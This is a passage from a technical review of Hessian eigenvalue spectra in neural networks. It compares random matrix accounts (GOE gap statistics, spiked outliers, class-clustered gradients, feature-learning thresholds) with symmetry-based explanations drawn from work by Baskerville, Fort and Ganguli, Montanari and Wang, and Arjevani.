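Many small off-diagonal blocks can together cause such a failure, as they can in random networks with many hidden units. A cosine of 0.31 means that a layer's own block accounts for about 10% of the squared length of the result, while the other 27 layers account for 90%, an average of 3.3% each. This may reconcile the finding with the theorem of Dong and colleagues on random networks, and with the near-block-diagonal patterns they cite for GPT-2 and OPT-125M, two smaller language models.

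A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained further on code, did even worse, with an error of 1.21 and a cosine near zero. This result is less reliable because an error this large suggests that rounding affected the products with random vectors. When those products are exact, the contributions of different layers are uncorrelated, so the squared error should average no more than 1.

### Gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues

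A random matrix theory can fail for the overall density and still describe the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, looked for this in small networks. Their reference was the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE), the family of Wigner matrices with normal entries. After rescaling to make the average gap 1, the gaps s in such a matrix closely follow

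p(s) = (πs/2)·e^(−πs²/4).

For independent random numbers, the density would be e^(−s). The two densities differ mainly at small gaps. In the GOE, 0.8% of gaps are shorter than a tenth of the average, compared with 9.5% for independent numbers.

The rescaling requires the average density, which Baskerville and colleagues estimated from two thirds of their matrices before measuring the gaps in the rest. They also used a statistic that needs no rescaling, the ratio r of two successive gaps. Both gaps lie in nearly the same part of the spectrum, so the density cancels. For the GOE the ratios closely follow

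p(r) = 27(r + r²) / (8(1 + r + r²)^(5/2)).

Lanczos cannot resolve individual gaps, so they computed full Hessians and all their eigenvalues. The models included:

- a classifier without hidden layers for MNIST, with 7,850 parameters
- networks with two and three hidden layers for MNIST, the larger with 20,060 parameters
- a new final layer for CIFAR-10, using features from a trained ResNet-34
- a reduced LeNet for CIFAR-10, which reached 69% accuracy
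- a network trained with squared loss to predict bicycle rentals from 13 features

The gaps or ratios matched the GOE in every case, although none of the densities was a semicircle. The Gauss–Newton term for the rental network also matched. In the MNIST and ResNet tests, neither training the model nor computing the Hessian over the whole dataset instead of a batch of 64 examples visibly changed the result. All these comparisons were made by eye from histograms, without a numerical test of fit.

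The treatment of zero eigenvalues is a weakness of the batch results. Baskerville and colleagues removed eigenvalues below 10⁻²⁰ in size, but rounding errors usually turn exact zeros into numbers larger than that. In the network with three hidden layers, the first layer has 10 units with 784 inputs each. Changing a unit's weights in a direction perpendicular to all 64 images in a batch leaves every output for that batch unchanged, so at least 7,200 eigenvalues, or 36%, must be exactly zero. The cut-off removed between 29% and 40%, so in some batches it kept zeros that rounding had disturbed.

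These disturbed zeros alone could produce GOE gaps, because rounding errors can act like a small random symmetric matrix. The problem is greater for the classifier without hidden layers, whose Hessian has at most 576 nonzero eigenvalues on a batch, and for the rental network's Gauss–Newton term, which has at most 64. The ratios computed over whole datasets largely avoid this problem, so they are the better evidence.

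### Why the gaps do not support a particular density

GOE gaps are not evidence for a semicircle or any other overall density. Replacing every eigenvalue λ of a large GOE matrix with e^(3λ) turns the semicircle into a lopsided curve with a long tail. But neighbouring gaps stretch by almost the same factor, which the rescaling removes, so their statistics stay the same. Wishart matrices also have GOE gaps, as do sums of Wishart and Wigner matrices, so the gaps cannot distinguish Pennington and Bahri's model from its rivals.

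Baskerville and colleagues illustrate the same point with Hessians of Gaussian random functions. By changing the covariance or adding outliers or zero eigenvalues, they obtained very different densities with indistinguishable gap ratios. They recommend that theories of the loss surface assume GOE statistics for the gaps but not for the density.

The gaps are evidence against some simple structures. If a Hessian consisted of many unconnected blocks, eigenvalues from different blocks would not repel each other, and the gaps would resemble those between independent numbers. The same should hold for Pennington and Worah's linear network with unlimited data, where each nonzero eigenvalue is a sum a + b, with a and b taken from separate lists. However, even weak coupling between blocks is enough to restore GOE gaps, so the gaps do not show that the off-diagonal blocks are large.

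Regular gaps also affect the test for power laws. Its cut-off of 0.043 is calculated for 1,000 independent numbers, which bunch together by chance. Eigenvalues with GOE gaps are spaced much more evenly, so if they followed a power law exactly, their distance from it would be only a few thousandths. By that standard, the distances of 0.009 to 0.032 that Xie and colleagues found are real departures, so the power law is an approximation even for the top 1,000 eigenvalues.

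### Predicting how outliers change with batch size

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, used these ideas to build a theory that does not assume a semicircle. They write the Hessian for a batch of b examples as

H = A + s(b)·X,

where A is the Hessian for unlimited data and X is random noise from the choice of examples. The factor s(b) shrinks as the batch grows. A has a fixed number of outliers, and nearly all its other eigenvalues are zero.

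The central assumption concerns the eigenvectors of X. Each must be spread evenly over all directions, as if someone had chosen it at random, a property known as quantum unique ergodicity. The noise then has no preferred alignment with A, and the R-transform gives the position of each outlier. An outlier of A at θ moves to

λ = θ + R(G(θ)),

where R is the R-transform of the noise and G is the Stieltjes transform of A's spectrum, which is close to 1/θ.

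For semicircular noise of variance σ²/b, this gives λ ≈ θ + σ²/(bθ). With θ = 10 and σ = 20, the outlier appears at 12.5 for a batch of 16 and at 10.6 for a batch of 64. The formula agrees with the observation of Finzi and colleagues that smaller samples have larger top eigenvalues. For noise of any shape, the approximation becomes

λ ≈ θ + m/b^v + (k/b^(2v))·(1/θ + c/θ²),

where m and k are the mean and variance of the noise eigenvalues at b = 1, v describes how quickly the noise shrinks, and c is a small correction for the nonzero bulk of A.

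The link between this theory and the measured gaps is indirect. For several classes of random matrix, the proofs of GOE gaps and of evenly spread eigenvectors rely on the same estimates. Baskerville and colleagues therefore consider evenly spread eigenvectors plausible wherever GOE gaps appear, but they have no proof for Hessians. GOE gaps alone do not imply evenly spread eigenvectors. For example, a diagonal matrix with the eigenvalues of a GOE matrix has GOE gaps, but each of its eigenvectors points along a single parameter.

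They tested the formula on the five largest eigenvalues of three networks, averaging over ten batches of each size. At every stage of training, they fitted the constants and the five values of θ anew. All three networks agreed very well before training, but not afterwards:

| Network | Dataset | Agreement during training |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Weaker in the early and middle stages, good again by epoch 250 |
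| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | Reasonable until about epoch 225, almost complete failure by epoch 300 |
| Small fully connected network | MNIST | Poor from epoch 1 |

Even the good fits do not clearly support the theory. If a batch Hessian is an average over b independently chosen examples, the noise must have mean zero and variance proportional to 1/b, so m must be 0 and v must be 1/2. In the fits, the best v was generally not 1/2, and m tended to grow during training. Batch normalisation could account for some of this in the ResNet, because it makes the loss on one example depend on the others in the batch, but the VGG-16 in this test did not use it. Another possible explanation is that the noise in a trained network is concentrated in the same directions as the outliers instead of being spread evenly.

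## Theories that add data structure or symmetry

Two lines of work try to explain the outliers measured in trained networks. One still models the bulk with a random matrix but adds a few directions in which the data produce a consistent signal. The other derives repeated eigenvalues from the structure of the network and its task, and attributes clusters and outliers to small departures from that structure.

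### How a signal leaves the bulk

Take a large Wigner matrix W with σ = 1, whose spectrum runs from −2 to 2, and add a signal of strength θ along a fixed unit vector u:

M = W + θuuᵀ.

A number z above the bulk is an eigenvalue of M if θ·uᵀ(z − W)⁻¹u = 1. In a large matrix the left-hand side is close to θG(z), where G is the Stieltjes transform of the semicircle. Beyond the bulk G is largest at the edge, where G(2) = 1, so a solution exists only if θ exceeds 1. It is

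z = θ + 1/θ.

A signal of strength θ = 0.9 leaves the largest eigenvalue at 2, while strengths of 1.5 and 3 produce outliers at 2.17 and 3.33. The outlier's eigenvector points towards the signal, with a squared cosine of 1 − 1/θ², or 0.56 and 0.89 respectively. Below the threshold, the top eigenvector is nearly orthogonal to u. Physicists and statisticians call this change the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

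Training can carry a matrix across such a threshold. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model without hidden layers that learns a rank-one target matrix from unlimited data. Each step of size ε multiplies the remaining share q of the random starting weights by 1 − ε, and the target's share grows to 1 − q. If the weight matrix is n × n and its starting entries have variance 1/n, the target stands out once 1 − q exceeds q, which takes seven steps with ε = 0.1. This result is about the weights rather than the Hessian. However, in a linear network with one hidden layer, the eigenvalues of H0 are sums of squared singular values of the weight matrices, so an outlier in either matrix raises a whole group of eigenvalues.

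### Gradients that cluster by class

The best-known Hessian model of this type comes from *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (Fort and Ganguli, 2019). It covers classification with cross-entropy and does not specify an architecture. A classifier has one output, called a logit, for each of its C classes, and converts the logits into probabilities p. Fort and Ganguli measured how each logit's gradient varies across examples. Gradients of the same logit pointed in similar directions, even for examples of other classes, while gradients of different logits were nearly perpendicular. They found this in fully connected and convolutional networks, both before and after training.

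They therefore wrote the gradient of logit k as a common vector c(k) plus noise that differs between examples. They dropped H1, because earlier measurements had traced the outliers to H0, and treated the common vectors, the noise and the logits as independent normal numbers. The Hessian is then approximately

Σ c(k)·P(k,l)·c(l)ᵀ + noise, where P(k,l) is the average of p(k)·(δ(k,l) − p(l)),

and δ(k,l) is 1 if k = l and 0 otherwise. This is a spiked matrix with a signal of low rank.

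Their simulation had 10 classes, 1,000 parameters and 300 examples. They chose the noise so that two gradients of the same logit had a cosine of 0.67, as in real networks. The noise then contributes about half as much to the trace as the signal. But the signal occupies only nine directions while the noise spreads over 1,000, so a typical outlier is about 230 times the average bulk eigenvalue.

There are nine signal directions rather than ten because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, which gives P a zero eigenvalue. Fort and Ganguli suggest that common vectors of unequal length would produce a tenth outlier, but unequal lengths cannot do this through the signal term, whose rank never exceeds that of P.

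The same model accounts for two other observations. In the simulation, 71% of the squared length of the loss gradient lay along the top ten eigenvectors of the Hessian, because the common vectors contribute to both. The largest eigenvalue also rose and then fell, as it does in training. It rises as the common vectors grow, then falls as increasingly confident predictions shrink P.

The model assumes that gradients cluster. For wide random networks, the calculation by Karakida and colleagues gives a reason for the clustering, since a nonzero average gradient for each output produces one large eigenvalue per output. Dropping H1 leaves a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so the model cannot be used to answer Pennington and Bahri's question about the index.

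### Negative outliers and directions that are hard to learn

H1 is essential in Montanari and Wang (2026), *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. Their network has one hidden layer with a fixed number of units, and training changes only the weights into those units. The d inputs are independent normal random variables, and the target depends on only a few directions in the input space. The number of examples n grows in proportion to d, with δ = n/d.

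Some of the relevant directions are hard to learn. In noiseless phase retrieval, for example, the target is the square of the input's component along a vector θ*. The inputs x and −x have the same target, so no average of inputs weighted by a function of the target can reveal θ*. When the target is a generic symmetric function of two components, the direction of their sum is easy to learn and the direction of their difference is hard. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of gradient steps, the weights remain nearly perpendicular to the hard directions as d grows.

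The Hessian does contain information about them. For a single hidden unit with output f(θ·x), it is a weighted covariance matrix,

H = (1/n) Σ c·xxᵀ, with c = ℓ″·f′² + ℓ′·f″,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The first part of c belongs to H0 and the second to H1. In phase retrieval, an untrained unit underestimates the largest targets, which makes ℓ′ negative on inputs with a large component along θ*. GELU, the activation function in their main example, curves upwards near zero, so these inputs tend to receive low or negative weights. The average curvature along θ* is therefore lower than in other directions. With few examples, sampling noise hides this difference inside the bulk. As δ grows the bulk narrows, and at a threshold a negative eigenvalue separates from it, with an eigenvector that points partly along θ*.

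For one GELU unit, Montanari and Wang calculate a threshold of about 6.0 examples per input dimension, which fits the success rates in their simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions. The best method known for phase retrieval needs only 0.5, so gradient descent requires about twelve times as much data. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and δ = 17.5, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed high. Gradient descent recovered θ* only later, and the gap between the two losses then closed. This delay is known as grokking.

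The proof covers the Hessian after any fixed number of steps. The claim that gradient descent then follows the negative eigenvector, over a time that grows with log d, rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

In this limit, the capacity ratio φ stays fixed at m/δ for a network with m hidden units, and H1 does not become negligible, as a theorem on Pennington and Bahri's index would need. The weights have also moved away from their random start. However, the number of hidden units is fixed, and the theorem for this limit describes points along a training run rather than critical points.

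### What depth and class sizes contribute

Deep linear networks allow a more direct approach, because their eigenvalues have explicit formulas. The formula for balanced layers by Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto takes the singular values of the weights as given. They also worked out those singular values for a network that has fitted its data. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the targets are class labels, coded as a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, a perfect fit gives

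largest eigenvalue = L·α^(1 − 1/L),

where L is the number of weight matrices and α the share of examples in the largest class. For L = 4, this is 0.71 if the largest class holds 10% of the examples and 2.38 if it holds half. The number of examples does not matter.

The formula predicted the largest eigenvalue of four-layer linear networks trained on 5,000 decorrelated images. It failed on raw images, where the largest eigenvalue no longer varied consistently with the size of the largest class. Natural images have a few dominant directions of variation, and these evidently matter more than the class sizes.

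For a network with two weight matrices, the theory gives the largest Hessian eigenvalue as the sum of the two matrices' largest squared singular values. An earlier analysis, which Singh and colleagues believe treated the Hessian as block-diagonal, gave the larger of the two squares instead. In trained networks, the measured value approached the sum. Singh and colleagues also state that the number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most the square of the smallest layer width, which would be 100 for a network with 784 inputs, wide hidden layers and 10 outputs. This bound is too low because it omits pairs of one nonzero and one zero singular value, and the correct number is 7,840.

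Deng and colleagues include these pairs, and their argument that depth alone can split the spectrum depends on them. The pairs form the lower group of eigenvalues, which are smaller than the rest by a factor of L. With tanh units after each layer, the ratio between the two groups still followed L for L from 2 to 7.

The title of their paper, *Depth, Not Data*, overstates the result, because the split needs a target of low rank, which is a property of the task. If the target used every input and output direction equally, no pair would have exactly one nonzero singular value, and the group of smaller eigenvalues would be empty. The theorem also requires the nonzero singular values to be nearly equal. This condition becomes stricter with depth, since the largest value may exceed the smallest by 41% for L = 2 but by only 14% for L = 10. Deng and colleagues remark the opposite, that the condition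 becomes easier to satisfy.

The factor of L also depends on the data being decorrelated. Singh and colleagues proved that the largest eigenvalue of a balanced network lies between some value and L times that value. In their tests with two weight matrices, the eigenvalue was close to the upper bound for whitened images and close to the lower bound for the original images. Most of the amplification by depth may therefore disappear with ordinary images.

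### Repeated eigenvalues from symmetry

Arjevani gives a more general account that does not require linear networks. It starts from the standard fact that when a rotation or reflection g leaves the Hessian H unchanged (gᵀHg = H), g maps each eigenvector v to an eigenvector gv with the same eigenvalue. If gv is not a multiple of v, that eigenvalue occurs more than once.

Reordering the coordinates does not change a matrix with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Such a matrix has one outlier eigenvalue and a group of equal eigenvalues, even when it is only 3 × 3, so the pattern does not require a large-matrix limit. Karakida and colleagues found that the kernel of a wide random network comes close to this form.

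Trained networks seldom have such symmetries exactly. Arjevani alters the network or the data until the symmetries are exact, calculates the repeated eigenvalues of this reference case, and then undoes the alteration. The repeated eigenvalues then split, some into clusters and others into outliers.

Most earlier symmetry arguments looked for transformations, such as renumbering the hidden units, that leave the weights unchanged. Arjevani shows that this approach misses many symmetries of the Hessian, and instead combines a symmetry of the network's derivatives with a symmetry of the data. Suppose that exchanging two input features can be compensated by exchanging the corresponding perturbations of the first layer's weights, and that exchanging the features doesn't change the data's distribution. Then exchanging the perturbations alone leaves the Hessian unchanged.

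### The two-Gaussian example

The data are points in the plane from two classes, normally distributed with variance 1 around (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units, two outputs and cross-entropy loss. One family of optimal weights has zero biases and

- first-layer rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1)
- second-layer rows (1, −a) and (−b, 1), with a and b positive
- output rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

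Let s = x1 + x2. Only the first unit of each hidden layer is active when s is positive, and only the second when s is negative. In both cases the difference between the two logits is 2s, which equals the log-odds between the classes. The network therefore outputs the true class probabilities, so for any given input the errors average to zero over the possible labels. As a result, H1 vanishes in the expected loss, including its contributions from the ReLU kinks, and the Hessian equals H0.

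Now change the weights slightly. Without biases, the resulting curvature is

δᵀHδ = c1·(A1² + A2²) + c2·(B1² + B2²).

A1 combines the changes that strengthen or weaken the response on the side s > 0, and B1 tilts the weight vector of the first unit. A2 and B2 do the same on the other side. The constants c1 ≈ 0.0260 and c2 ≈ 0.0578 are averages over the data. The squared coefficients of the weight changes sum to 8 in each A and 2 in each B, so the nonzero eigenvalues are 8c1 and 2c2, each occurring twice. Adding the biases in two stages gives this table.

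| Network | Parameters | Zero eigenvalues | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biases | 12 | 8 | 0.208 (twice), 0.116 (twice) |
| Biases in the hidden layers | 16 | 10 | 0.392 (twice), 0.116 (twice), 0.048 (twice) |
| Biases in all layers | 18 | 12 | 0.499, 0.392, 0.116 (twice), 0.056, 0.048 |

The pairs occur because the two sides of the input space use separate weights. Exchanging the sides leaves the curvature unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of every weight change on one side. Both symmetries hold for any a and b, even though exchanging the units changes the weights unless a = b.

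The output bias acts on both sides, so it breaks the second symmetry. Two of the three pairs of equal eigenvalues then split, with one eigenvalue keeping its old value and the other rising, as Cauchy's interlacing theorem requires when one effective dimension is added to a matrix with a repeated eigenvalue. The resulting spectrum has a large group of zeros, two leading eigenvalues and a few smaller ones.

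Arjevani found that Adam consistently reached this family of minima. In wider networks, it reached larger copies of the same solution, whose extra weights mostly add flat directions.

### More classes, regression and real data

With k classes, Arjevani places the centres at random on a sphere in k dimensions and uses 2k units in each hidden layer. The reference case replaces these with the closest set of perpendicular centres, which makes all classes equivalent. In this case, with k = 15, only 29 of the 1,800 Hessian eigenvalues stay well away from zero as the problem grows. One of these eigenvalues occurs 14 times, and restoring the original centres splits it into 14 outliers. This explains why the number of outliers follows the number of classes.

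The reference is not especially close here. The singular values of a square matrix of random unit vectors spread over roughly 0 to 2, while those of the perpendicular centres all equal 1. Each centre turns by only about 30 degrees, but some weighted combinations of the centres nearly vanish and others are about twice as long as in the reference, so general bounds on how far eigenvalues move give little information. Symmetry predicts how many eigenvalues belong together, but predicting how widely they spread in a large problem requires the distribution of those singular values, which comes from random matrix theory.

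In a regression example, the target is the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) over d independent normal inputs, and the network again has two hidden layers, now with d units each. For d = 10, the Hessian at a family of global minima has at least 120 zero eigenvalues out of 231, and the other 111 take at most ten distinct values because of symmetry.

That count requires a measure of distance in parameter space under which the symmetries are rotations or reflections. The eigenvalues depend on the measure, and under the ordinary one, repeated eigenvalues can spread out, which Arjevani calls spectral refraction. In a network trained on MNIST, he found that the eigenvalues formed narrow bands under a measure adapted to the classes and broader clusters under the ordinary one. Part of that construction was fitted to the trained network, so the result shows that the account can describe a real spectrum, but not that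 it can predict one.

The calculation also extends to a simplified version of the image classifier AlexNet, with one channel per convolutional layer and no biases. For a d × d image and a suitable measure of distance, one eigenvalue grows like d⁴ and eight grow like d², while the other nonzero eigenvalues stay bounded.

### Testing the objections to random matrix accounts

Arjevani argues that random matrix models leave the main question open because they assume the spectrum's structure instead of deriving it. Three of his more specific objections can be checked against the spiked models above.

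The pattern appears in tiny networks, where no large-matrix limit applies. This does not by itself rule out a spiked model, because a low-rank signal produces large eigenvalues at any size, and only the shape of the bulk and the exact threshold require a limit. But the two-Gaussian network contradicts Fort and Ganguli's more basic assumption that gradients cluster. At the two class centres, the gradients of the logit difference have a cosine of only 2/42 (about 0.05), because the two sides share only the output biases. The model allows one outlier for two classes, but the network has two leading eigenvalues of similar size. Fort and Ganguli did measure clustering in larger networks, where classes share many more units.

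Regression is a problem for any theory that ties outliers to classes or outputs. Arjevani's regression network has one output, yet its number of outliers grows in proportion to the input dimension d. Fort and Ganguli's model does not cover this case, and the rule of one large eigenvalue per output predicts only one. Montanari and Wang's theory does apply to regression, since its outliers come from the input directions that determine the target. In Arjevani's example, all d directions determine the target. This violates the theory's assumption that the number of relevant directions is fixed, but the theory still suggests that the number of outliers should grow with d. The objection therefore applies to class-based signals, not to spiked matrices in general.

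The third objection is that the many zero eigenvalues persist with unlimited data, so the zeros in H0 cannot be explained by having more parameters than effective examples. This also exposes a flaw in Fort and Ganguli's noise term. As the number of examples grows, independent noise averages to a multiple of the identity, so all the bulk eigenvalues approach the same small positive number and none is zero. Other random matrix calculations do not have this flaw. Pennington and Worah also assumed unlimited data, but because they kept the network's actual structure, they found that half the eigenvalues of a linear network are zero. Couto and colleagues, whose work Arjevani lists among the random matrix accounts, likewise found exact zeros in a network with a quadratic activation and one output.

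### Where the two approaches meet

In those two calculations, the zero eigenvalues come from redundancy in the weights, and random matrix theory gives the distribution of the rest. The outliers that Karakida and colleagues describe also reflect a symmetry, because reordering the examples barely changes the kernel of a wide random network.

Arjevani's result for random initialisation combines the approaches. For the two-Gaussian data, he averages the Hessian over random weights in a network with two hidden layers of h units. Renumbering the units in either layer does not change the average, so one positive eigenvalue occurs at least (h − 1)² times. This eigenvalue is at most of order 1/h. For h = 100, it accounts for at least 9,801 of the 10,602 eigenvalues. He then proves that, with probability approaching 1 as h grows, nearly all the Hessian eigenvalues of a single random network are also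 close to zero. The conclusion concerns large random matrices, but the proof uses symmetry rather than the semicircle or Marchenko–Pastur law.

Baskerville and colleagues found regular gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues, which limits how exact any symmetry can be in a trained network. An exact symmetry would divide the Hessian into unconnected blocks, and eigenvalues from different blocks do not repel one another. If symmetry shapes these spectra, it must be broken strongly enough to mix neighbouring eigenvalues, even where clusters and outliers remain visible.
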